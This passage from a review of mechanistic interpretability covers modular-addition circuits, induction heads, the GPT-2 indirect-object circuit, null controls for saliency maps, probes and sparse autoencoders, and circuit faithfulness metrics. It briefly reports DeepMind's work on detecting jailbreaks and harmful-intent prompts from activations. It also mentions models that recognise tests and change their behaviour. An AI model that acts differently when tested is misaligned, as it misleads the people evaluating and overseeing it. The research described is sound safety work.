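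The evidence for this was unusually good. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, and replacing the real scores with that sum slightly improved the network's predictions. Removing the key frequencies reduced the network to guessing, and removing all the others slightly improved its performance. The explanation also showed that grokking was less sudden than it looked, because the circuit had been forming for thousands of passes before the network's answers improved.

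*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue that networks can solve even easy problems in ways people wouldn't think of. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents it to philosophers as a case study. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) calls the task "a canonical problem".

### The pizza

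Five months after the clock paper appeared, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described similar networks that solved the problem differently. Step 2 of the clock method multiplies coordinates, which attention can do fairly easily. The researchers trained some networks on a 59-hour clock with attention fixed so that it could not adapt to the input. These networks still arranged the numbers in circles, but then took the midpoint between the points for the two inputs.

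The midpoint between 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies in the direction of 7, as does the midpoint between 8 and 6. The midpoint between 12 and 2 lies in the direction of 1, at the other end of the same line. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line between 1 and 7. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

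The method fails when the inputs are opposite each other. The sum of 10 and 4 is 2, and the sum of 11 and 5 is 4, but both midpoints are at the centre of the dial. This weakness makes it possible to tell the two methods apart. If w is the angle of one step, the scores are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. It is 0.5 for 9 and 5, and zero for 10 and 4. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores. The clock formula explained about 75%, high enough that someone who tested only that formula might have accepted it.

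In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues report that only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly had arranged the numbers in clean circles. Among those with two to four layers, 6% to 12% had. The rest used lines, three-dimensional curves and other shapes, which the team left for later work. Yet *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle "a robust empirical regularity" and cites seven studies that found it. Zhong and colleagues' strict definition of a circle probably explains some of the difference, and training methods may explain more. Networks seem to find the circle, the textbook solution, often, but it isn't clear how often.

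Later researchers have tried to unify the clock and pizza algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that both start from the same circles and differ in what attention does with them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 12 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4 is 5. In a network, each circle narrows the answer down to a few candidates, and only the right answer fits all of the circles well. If this is correct, researchers agree about the algorithm at a high level and disagree about how particular networks carry it out.

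Many papers have imitated this work. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of frequencies in networks that read their inputs one at a time. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the problem to sums of up to five numbers. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) covers other operations, such as multiplication, but warns that some have no neat algorithm to look for.

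### Two explanations of the same network

The most ambitious imitation of the work on clock addition led to a dispute. Clock addition is an example of a group, a set of operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. Turning a clock's hour hand by nine hours and then by five has the same effect as turning it by two. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects in a row also form a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with a single hidden layer to combine two rearrangements, and argued that the networks used a general version of the clock method.

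Mathematicians can assign a matrix, or table of numbers, to each rearrangement so that combining rearrangements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Such an assignment is called a representation, and most groups have several. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network does the following:

1. It looks up the matrices for the two inputs, a and b.
2. It multiplies them, which gives the matrix for the correct answer, ab.
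3. For each candidate c, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This total, called the trace, is highest when c is correct.

On a clock, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is just twice the clock score.

In their main network, the traces for two representations explained 85% of the variance in the output scores. Removing the matrix product for the more important representation made the network worse than guessing. They found the same pattern across seven groups and two kinds of network, although networks with different random starts often learned different representations. However, the matrix product accounted for only 11% of the variance in the neurons that mattered most. Most of the rest came from the two separate input matrices, and the team had no detailed account of how the neurons multiplied them.

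In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment. They found no sign that the network was multiplying matrices, except in the simplest representation, which records only whether a rearrangement needs an odd or even number of swaps. Instead, they found that almost every neuron took a few fixed values, one for each coset, which is a set of rearrangements with something in common, such as moving the first object to third place.

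One neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement moves the first object to fifth place. If b happens first, it moves the first object to some position, and a then moves the object in some position to fifth place. The first object ends up in fifth place only if those two positions are the same. The network gives the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron takes the value of the position b moves the first object to and subtracts the value of the position a moves to fifth place. If b moves the object to second place and a moves second place to fifth, the total is 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron doesn't fire. If a moves fourth place to fifth instead, the total is 2 − (−2) = 4 and the neuron fires, which rules out any answer with the first object in fifth place. Some mismatches give a negative total, which ReLU turns into zero, so the network needs other neurons with the signs reversed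 to detect them. With neurons for all 25 combinations of object and place, the network can identify any rearrangement.

Two teams could read the same data differently because, for the representation that mattered most, the trace equals the number of objects that the correct answer and the candidate put in the same place, minus one. A network that multiplies matrices and one that counts matching places would therefore produce the same pattern of scores. Stander and colleagues concluded that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted their own theory equally well, and they couldn't reproduce the rest.

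They then tested their theory by intervening on 128 networks. They predicted that reversing the sign of one input's contribution would stop the values from cancelling, and accuracy fell to zero. They predicted that reversing both signs would do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. They also expected replacing ReLU with the absolute value to help, because the neurons would then fire on every mismatch, and the error shrank to almost nothing. Most readers would have found this convincing.

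*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. The network learns a small set of vectors, and the matrices from the first theory shuffle these vectors among themselves. The main example has five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and each neuron corresponds to one of the 25 possible pairs. A neuron fits this description if and only if it fits both earlier ones.

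Chughtai and colleagues hadn't been able to explain why networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues' new account also explained this, by showing that the more common one needs a set of only five vectors, and so at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

The team tested each explanation more strictly than an intervention would, by turning it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying all 14,400 inputs. If the explanation leaves too much out, the program can't guarantee anything. Across the 100 networks they trained, the coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0% accuracy. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and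 the team found that it was wrong or incomplete for many of those.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions on a network they knew the coset theory couldn't explain, and the results went in the same direction. So although an intervention can refute an explanation, passing one supports it less than it seems to. A guarantee is stronger support, but failing to get one may only mean that the program was too cautious.

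*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* opens with this dispute as a fair warning. The researchers knew the task completely and could inspect every weight of a very small network, yet two teams published incompatible accounts and the third claims to understand only about half of its networks. But the field also handled the dispute well. The second team used the first team's design, and the third explained what each had seen, which Kuhn's rival schools of optics rarely managed to do.

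Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) have since built on the result in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*. Before training began, they used the multiplication table for rearrangements of five objects to calculate which 16 of 120 dimensions a network would need to represent them. Networks confined to those dimensions learned to generalise after a median of 150 steps, compared with 64,050 for ordinary networks. When the researchers excluded the necessary dimensions, accuracy stopped rising near a ceiling that they had also calculated. Ordinary networks moved towards the predicted dimensions during training, and all twenty learned the representation that the earlier teams had identified.

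Huygens extended Galileo's work on slopes to a new problem in much the same way. But Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction is meaningless for tasks without algebraic structure. Even on a group task, it does no better than choosing dimensions at random if an ordinary encoder processes the inputs first.

### Induction heads

Induction heads come from language models, so the same objection doesn't apply to them. Barez and colleagues use them as a case study in three chapters, on features, circuits and how networks learn.

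The induction circuit needs two kinds of attention head. Suppose a story introduces a character with the invented name Vessik Tarn, and "Vessik" appears again a page later. An earlier head has already marked each word with the word before it, so "Tarn" is marked as coming after "Vessik". The induction head attends to the word with that mark and raises the probability that "Tarn" comes next. Because the name is invented, the model can't have memorised it and must be copying it from the text.

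Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic went much further in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), suggesting that induction heads might produce most of a model's in-context learning, meaning its ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability by comparing errors late in a text with errors near the start. In models with up to 13 billion weights, it improved sharply at the point in training when induction heads appeared. Models with one layer, which can't form induction heads, showed no such jump. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that they had strong causal evidence for small models made only of attention layers, but mostly correlations for large ones.

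The larger claim has not held up well. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt removed different kinds of heads from 12 language models and tested whether the models could still learn a task from a few examples. They found that this depended mainly on "function vector" heads, which carry a summary of the task, such as "give the opposite of this word", especially in larger models. But many of these heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training, so the original theory may have identified a stage in their development. The two studies also measured different abilities. The earlier one measured how well models predict later text, and copying helps more with that than with learning a new task.

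Even the parts of the circuit don't match individual attention heads as neatly as they do in the diagrams. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a single head often does several jobs, and work by Bushnaq's team suggests that a single head need not perform the circuit's first step, attending to the previous word, on its own.

The basic finding has survived all this and has led to further discoveries. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, 2025) describes a second type of induction head, which copies the meaning of a whole word instead of its exact pieces. Models use these heads to translate words, and they use the original type for nonsense text, which they can only copy exactly. Feucht's team found the new heads by asking how a known mechanism would have to change to handle a related problem.

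### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues set out to show that they could explain a natural behaviour in a real language model. They chose sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small usually completes with "Mary". They traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to direct attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

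They judged the circuit by three standards: whether it behaves like the whole model, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether every part is necessary. On its own, the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's average preference for "Mary" over "John". It did worse on completeness. When the team removed the most damaging sets of heads it could find, the circuit and the full model often reacted differently. The team also found backup heads that take over when the name movers are missing, and heads that make the right answer less likely for no obvious reason. Later work has shown that scores like the 87% depend heavily on how researchers remove the rest of the model.

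This circuit has had more influence as a demonstration of method than as a finding about names. Michael Hanna and colleagues (2023) followed a similar procedure to explain how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. The most impressive imitation is *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, by Jack Merullo and colleagues (2024), who used the circuit for names to diagnose and fix a failure on another task. They gave GPT-2 medium a list of coloured objects and asked for the colour of one of them. About 78% of the heads involved were the same as in the circuit for names, but the model got only 49.6% of the answers right. The heads that suppress the wrong name were not doing the equivalent job for colours. When the team intervened on four heads to make them do it, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

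The circuit also seems to appear in larger models, within limits. Curt Tigges and colleagues (2024) studied models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights and found that the overall algorithm stayed much the same during training, even when different heads took over its steps. The 2025 benchmark *MIB* uses the same task to test methods on several newer models.

### Toy problems and frontier models

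Critics object that these results come from toy tasks and small models, so we can learn little from them about the systems people worry about. But an exemplar can be a toy problem, and should be judged by how far its solution extends. Physicists learned a great deal from a ball rolling down a slope, which is also a toy problem.

Addition is the best test case because researchers have studied it in both small networks and large language models. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* said in 2024 that it was still hard to explain how large models do modular addition. A year later, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied ordinary addition in three open models with between six and eight billion weights. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they argue that these models place numbers on a helix, which is a circle stretched along a line, and combine them with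 the clock method, a solution first found in a one-layer network.

In the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model adds 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the answer along one path. Along another, it seems to look up the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Finding the last digit is modular addition on a ten-hour clock, but the graph shows a lookup table rather than a rotation. The two accounts may still be compatible, because a transcoder might represent a smooth circle as a list of separate latents. Without an experiment that distinguishes these possibilities, nobody can say whether Claude also uses the clock method.

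Induction heads are the strongest candidate for a settled exemplar. Researchers from different programmes accept that these heads exist, have found them in models of many sizes, and have used them to discover other mechanisms. Researchers dispute how much in-context learning induction heads explain, but this doesn't weaken the case for treating them as an exemplar.

The indirect-object circuit is an exemplar of how to investigate a model, and researchers copy the procedure used to find it even though they doubt that the circuit is complete. Work on modular addition and its extension to groups has produced the most precise predictions, but these are useful mainly to people who study how small networks learn. All of these examples belong to the mechanistic branch, and someone trained on saliency maps and SHAP scores could work in explainable AI for years without needing any of them.

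The field lacks an exemplar for the behaviours that now worry developers most. A student who has mastered the clock, induction heads and the GPT-2 circuit will know how to find a mechanism when the task is simple and the right answer is obvious. Researchers studying a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour can borrow the techniques, but none of these cases shows what a complete explanation of that behaviour would look like.

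## Whether the methods pass control tests

Researchers could check the clock and the group networks closely because they knew what those networks were supposed to do. With a large language model they usually don't know, so they have to trust their tools. They can test a tool with a null control, which means trying it on something that contains nothing to find, such as an untrained network. They can also repeat the analysis and see whether the answer stays the same.

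*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, made null controls well known in interpretability. If a saliency map reflects what an image model has learned, it should change completely when someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers. Some maps hardly changed. Guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, still outlined the object in the picture, as an edge detector would without using the model at all. Other methods passed, including the simplest, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Some saliency methods can therefore produce maps that look convincing for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned.

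### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. These were false alarms, which occurred because the analysis separately tests each of the many small volumes in a brain scan. With 50,000 tests and a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm on each, about 50 volumes will look active by chance. Researchers can prevent this by using a stricter threshold when they run many tests.

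Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar but worse problem. They cite studies in which saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction produced plausible explanations of random networks. A stricter statistical threshold won't fix the harder cases, because the effects are large enough that, for example, a probe on a random network can beat guessing by a wide margin.

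Their remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify what they want to explain, which kinds of explanation they would accept, and how they measure error. They would then report how uncertain the answer is and compare it with the answers for networks that lack the mechanism. To make the comparison, they run the same analysis on B random networks and calculate

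p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where k is the number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one. If there are 20 random networks and none of them does as well, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues tested probes by comparing trained networks with random ones. They first used BERT, an older language model from Google, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes at every layer distinguished positive sentences from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers.

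A third experiment tested whether a small model's activations reveal where places are on a map. This time the team kept the model's embeddings, the numbers it first assigns to each piece of text, and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than 38%. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the model learns something about location beyond what its embeddings contain. That may be true, but random layers lose information, so they are easier to beat than the embeddings alone.

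BERT may still have learned something about parts of speech. But much of the information is already in the words, and random layers preserve it. A successful probe is therefore good evidence that the activations contain the information, but poor evidence that the network computed it.

### Autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the normal models, on several versions with random weights, and on a control in which each word received new random numbers every time it appeared.

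Heap and colleagues then scored 100 latents from each autoencoder using the most popular method. As in the tests that Tigges and colleagues ran on neurons, a language model has to use a written description to predict what activates each latent, in this case which words. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models.

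This result is less damaging to autoencoders than it sounds. Language has sparse structure before any network processes it, because most words are absent from most texts. A random network scrambles the numbers for the word "Gospel", but in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can still learn a latent for it. The description of that latent would be accurate, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned.

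Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to fire on one word or a few, however deep the layer. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. A simple measure of this variety therefore showed a difference that the popular score had not.

The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title identifies the metrics as the problem, which seems right. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. Earlier research on chess had found that autoencoders extract much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. The results may differ because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, aren't necessarily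 rare in the way words are.

### Different seeds, different features

An autoencoder starts training from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. If autoencoders find a network's real features, the seed shouldn't matter much. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B and changed only the seed. The autoencoders shared 30% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

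*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted two latents as the same if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45°. Two random directions would rarely meet this threshold, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions they are almost always close to 90° apart. On average, an individual latent reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Most latents reappeared nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never did. The average is much higher than 30%, but that figure came from a different model, number of latents and matching rule.

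The unstable latents also mattered less, since removing them made little difference to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many to allow for how rarely they fire. Descriptions of the unstable latents mentioned substrings, such as fragments of words, 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the stable latents. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

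Taken together, the unstable latents from different runs still covered much the same region of the activation space, but each autoencoder divided that region differently. Researchers can therefore trust that there is something to find in such a region, but they shouldn't read much into any single latent. As a partial fix, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and used them to initialize a new autoencoder. It was more stable than a standard one and explained the activations about as well.

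Training on more data helps too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For one type of autoencoder on Google's Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was often close to the reference well before the latents were, so someone who stopped training once the reconstruction looked good could end up with a dictionary that mostly disagreed with the one from a longer run. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that the dictionaries will agree given enough data, but the proof assumes that there is a single best dictionary to find, and much of the debate is about whether there is one.

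### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and set the number of active latents to match the data. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, which would normally be considered decent, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, and the best found 43%. Nearly all the features the autoencoders found were common ones.

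The team then compared normal autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with ones whose training was restricted. In one version, each latent has a random direction that training can't change. In another, the part that activates each latent is random and fixed instead. In the mildest version, training can change the direction, but its cosine similarity to the random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.

The match that Korznikov and colleagues report between handicapped and normal autoencoders holds mostly for the mildest handicapped version. It explained 79% of the variance where a normal autoencoder explained 85%, and its latents scored 0.88 for readability against 0.90. It also matched the normal autoencoder at editing facts, for example making the model output Japan as the country Paris is in while still outputting French as the language Parisians speak. The versions with completely fixed parts explained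 only about 60% of the variance and scored about 0.6 on editing, against 0.72–0.74 for normal autoencoders.

The mildest version also isn't very random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

to a feature at right angles to that starting point. For two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions, the typical similarity is about 1/√2304, or 0.02. The limit therefore leaves a latent plenty of room to learn. The completely fixed versions are a better null control, and normal autoencoders clearly beat them at reconstruction and editing. They didn't clearly beat them at matching single latents to known concepts, where fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as learned ones. With 73,728 latents to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by luck.

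Some of the tests are themselves unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders. On two of the tests, scores at some settings fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoder worse. When Chanin compared four variants of the same design, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. The most reliable test of quality used 113 datasets, up from five in the older version. Designers often justify changes to autoencoders with small improvements on these tests, so some of the apparent progress is probably noise.

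### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical test in 2025. They reasoned that autoencoders that work well should help with something people already want to do, and chose the task of detecting users with harmful intentions from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some containing jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, which included new jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

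The method to beat was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation x by a learned weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + b

The autoencoder version did the same with a small number of latents instead of the raw activations. The team expected it to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few clean concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

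The linear probe generalized better than the detectors built from autoencoder latents. Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. On unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe scored over 0.999. Detectors that used a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Detectors with about 20 latents could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did slightly worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the autoencoder was probably discarding relevant information.

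This was one of several disappointments that led the team to put less work into autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same across a wide range of datasets. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they admit that they at first believed promising results for autoencoders, but the advantage disappeared each time they looked hard for a better method to compare against.

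Samuel Marks objected that DeepMind's experiment didn't really test autoencoders, because even a perfect one might not produce a better detector if harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. Another commenter imagined that the model has a concept, "schmarmful", that nearly always matches the benchmark's "harmful" label. A linear probe trained on the benchmark's labels will learn the benchmark's concept, while a good autoencoder should find the model's. The commenter thought predicting something the model does, such as whether it refuses, would be a fairer test.

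This is a good objection, and Smith and colleagues had already said they were less sure than before that even an ideal autoencoder should perform better. Neel Nanda, who was on the team, replied to Marks that the decision was based on many failures, and that it shouldn't be so hard to find good uses for a technique if it is as powerful as people hoped. Marks and Nanda both seem right. If researchers have labelled examples of the concept they want to detect, they should use a linear probe. But the result is much weaker evidence about whether latents correspond to anything in the model.

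Autoencoders did help with the experiment itself. One of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. They removed differences like this before training the final detectors, so the autoencoder may have contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws with simpler tools, but someone still has to think of looking. Smith and colleagues regard the few other clear successes as rather niche, such as using latents that detect regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text.

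Some researchers remain hopeful about autoencoders. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga reports getting no help from them in research, but still considers them the best attempt so far to find a language model's concepts.

### Patching and steering

Patching measures a causal effect directly. Méloux and colleagues accept that this effect has one correct value for a given model, set of prompts and intervention. Researchers can go wrong when they conclude from the effect that the mechanism is located in the patched component, because the model may have backup components, and patching can also activate a route that the model doesn't normally use.

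*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* recommends trying several kinds of altered prompts because they can give different results. Unnatural prompts can also push activations into states the model rarely enters, which may create effects that don't occur in normal use. Automated searches for circuits are less trustworthy than single patches. Méloux and colleagues cite work in which such searches found circuits in random networks and gave different answers after minor changes to the procedure, partly because several explanations can fit the same evidence.

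An obvious null control for steering is to add a random direction of the same size. If that changes the behaviour just as much, the effect isn't specific to the original direction. A direction can pass this control and still be unreliable. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that steering may work on some inputs, fail on others and have unintended effects. They also describe a "refusal" feature that researchers found in chat data but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

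It is also unclear whether autoencoders provide better directions than simpler methods. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions *AxBench*, which according to its title found that even simple baselines steer better than autoencoders, and a reply which according to its title found that autoencoders can win after all. A direction that classifies texts well also doesn't necessarily steer the model. One commenter on DeepMind's results had found that the directions learned by linear probes did only the first, while subtracting the average activations of one group of texts from those of another gave a direction that did both.

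### Which claims hold up

Researchers can only validate a method for a particular kind of claim, and each of these methods supports some claims much better than others.

| Method | Reasonably well supported | Not supported by the method alone |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps that pass the random-weights test | The map depends on what the model learned | The map fully explains the prediction |
| Linear probes | A known concept is detectable, including in new data if tested there | The model computed the concept or uses it |
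| Sparse autoencoders | Latents can suggest hypotheses and reveal flaws in data | A single latent is one of the model's own units |
| Patching | A specific change has this effect on these prompts | The patched component is the whole mechanism |
| Steering | A direction changes behaviour on the inputs tested | It will work elsewhere, or is how the model represents the concept |

The other research programmes need the same scrutiny. Researchers who study neurons directly avoid the seed problem, because everyone who studies a given model gets the same neurons. But patterns in the text alone could still make a neuron's description accurate, so a high score means more if the same test on a random network gives a low one. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test transcoders, which attribution graphs depend on, and they don't assume their numbers would carry over.

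The computing these controls require is a poor reason to skip them. Méloux and colleagues note that some, such as randomly rotating the activations at one layer, take no more computing than running the model once. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them, but not pragmatists, because a method can also score well on a test of usefulness without having found anything in the model.

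## Whether researchers agree on what counts as success

Passing a null control shows that a method responds to something in the trained network, but not that the resulting explanation is right. To test the explanation, some researchers check how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. Others check whether a rival explanation would do equally well, whether the experiments support the claim as worded, or whether people can use the result. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another.

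### Three tests for a circuit

The usual tests for a circuit come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studied how GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence. F is average performance on the task, such as how far the logit for "Mary" is above the logit for "John". F(M) is the whole model's performance, F(C) is the circuit's performance with everything else ablated, and C∖K is the circuit without some set of parts K.

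- A circuit is faithful if it performs like the model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- It is complete if the two still match after researchers remove the same parts from both, so that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of the circuit's parts.
- It is minimal if every part v matters in some situation. For each v, there must be a set K of other parts for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

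Nobody can fully check the completeness of a 26-head circuit, because there are about 67 million possible sets of heads to remove. Researchers instead compare the circuit and the model after removing random sets of heads, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny network to show why faithfulness isn't enough. The network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A or only B is perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size. But if someone switches off A, the A circuit stops working while the network still works through B. Only the circuit with both nodes responds as the network does when researchers set each node separately.

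The tests are harder to satisfy together in a language model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes 79 attention heads that, on their own, keep about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the right label. A larger set of 189 heads does better than the intact model but, by the paper's own account, falls short on minimality. It is also debatable whether a circuit that outperforms the model is faithful to it, because the circuit presumably leaves out components that lower the model's performance, and those are part of how the model works.

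### The score depends on how parts are removed

Researchers usually report faithfulness as a percentage:

faithfulness = (circuit's logit difference ÷ model's logit difference) × 100

If the preference for "Mary" is 3.0 in the model and 2.6 in the circuit, the score is 87%, the figure the original study reported for its circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed that this number depends heavily on how researchers remove the rest of the model. Researchers can replace an activation with zero, its average over other prompts, or its value on one other prompt (resampling). They can cut off a whole component or only some of its connections, and treat all positions in the sentence alike or distinguish between them. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

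The original 87% came from replacing whole components with averages at particular positions. When Miller and colleagues cut connections instead, the typical score rose well above 100%. Cutting connections is arguably the fairer test, because the original study described its circuit in terms of connections. Resampling instead of averaging lowered the scores, and some combinations of choices put them below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name higher than the right one.

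Even the order of the arithmetic changes the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. In the actual tests, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A few single-prompt scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero.

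Other circuits have similar problems. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one circuit's logit difference was 3.48 times the model's, and another's was 0.07 times. A circuit's score can also depend on the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) includes a GPT-2 circuit whose faithfulness score changed from −0.12 to 0.20 when the names in the prompts came in a different order.

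Even when the right answer is known, researchers can disagree about which parts of a model belong in a circuit, because the answer depends on how they remove parts. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers that engineers had compiled from programs instead of training. One of them calculates what share of the letters so far are "x", and one of its connections carries only the position of each letter. Setting that connection to zero destroys the position, so the circuit appears to need it. Resampling, which swaps in the connection's value from another text, makes it appear unnecessary, because the first letter is first in every text and the position doesn't change. Earlier researchers had scored three automatic methods against the circuit that zeroing requires, although the methods used or approximated resampling, and all three fell short. When Miller and colleagues adjusted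 the methods to test connections and scored them against the circuit that resampling requires, all three got it exactly right.

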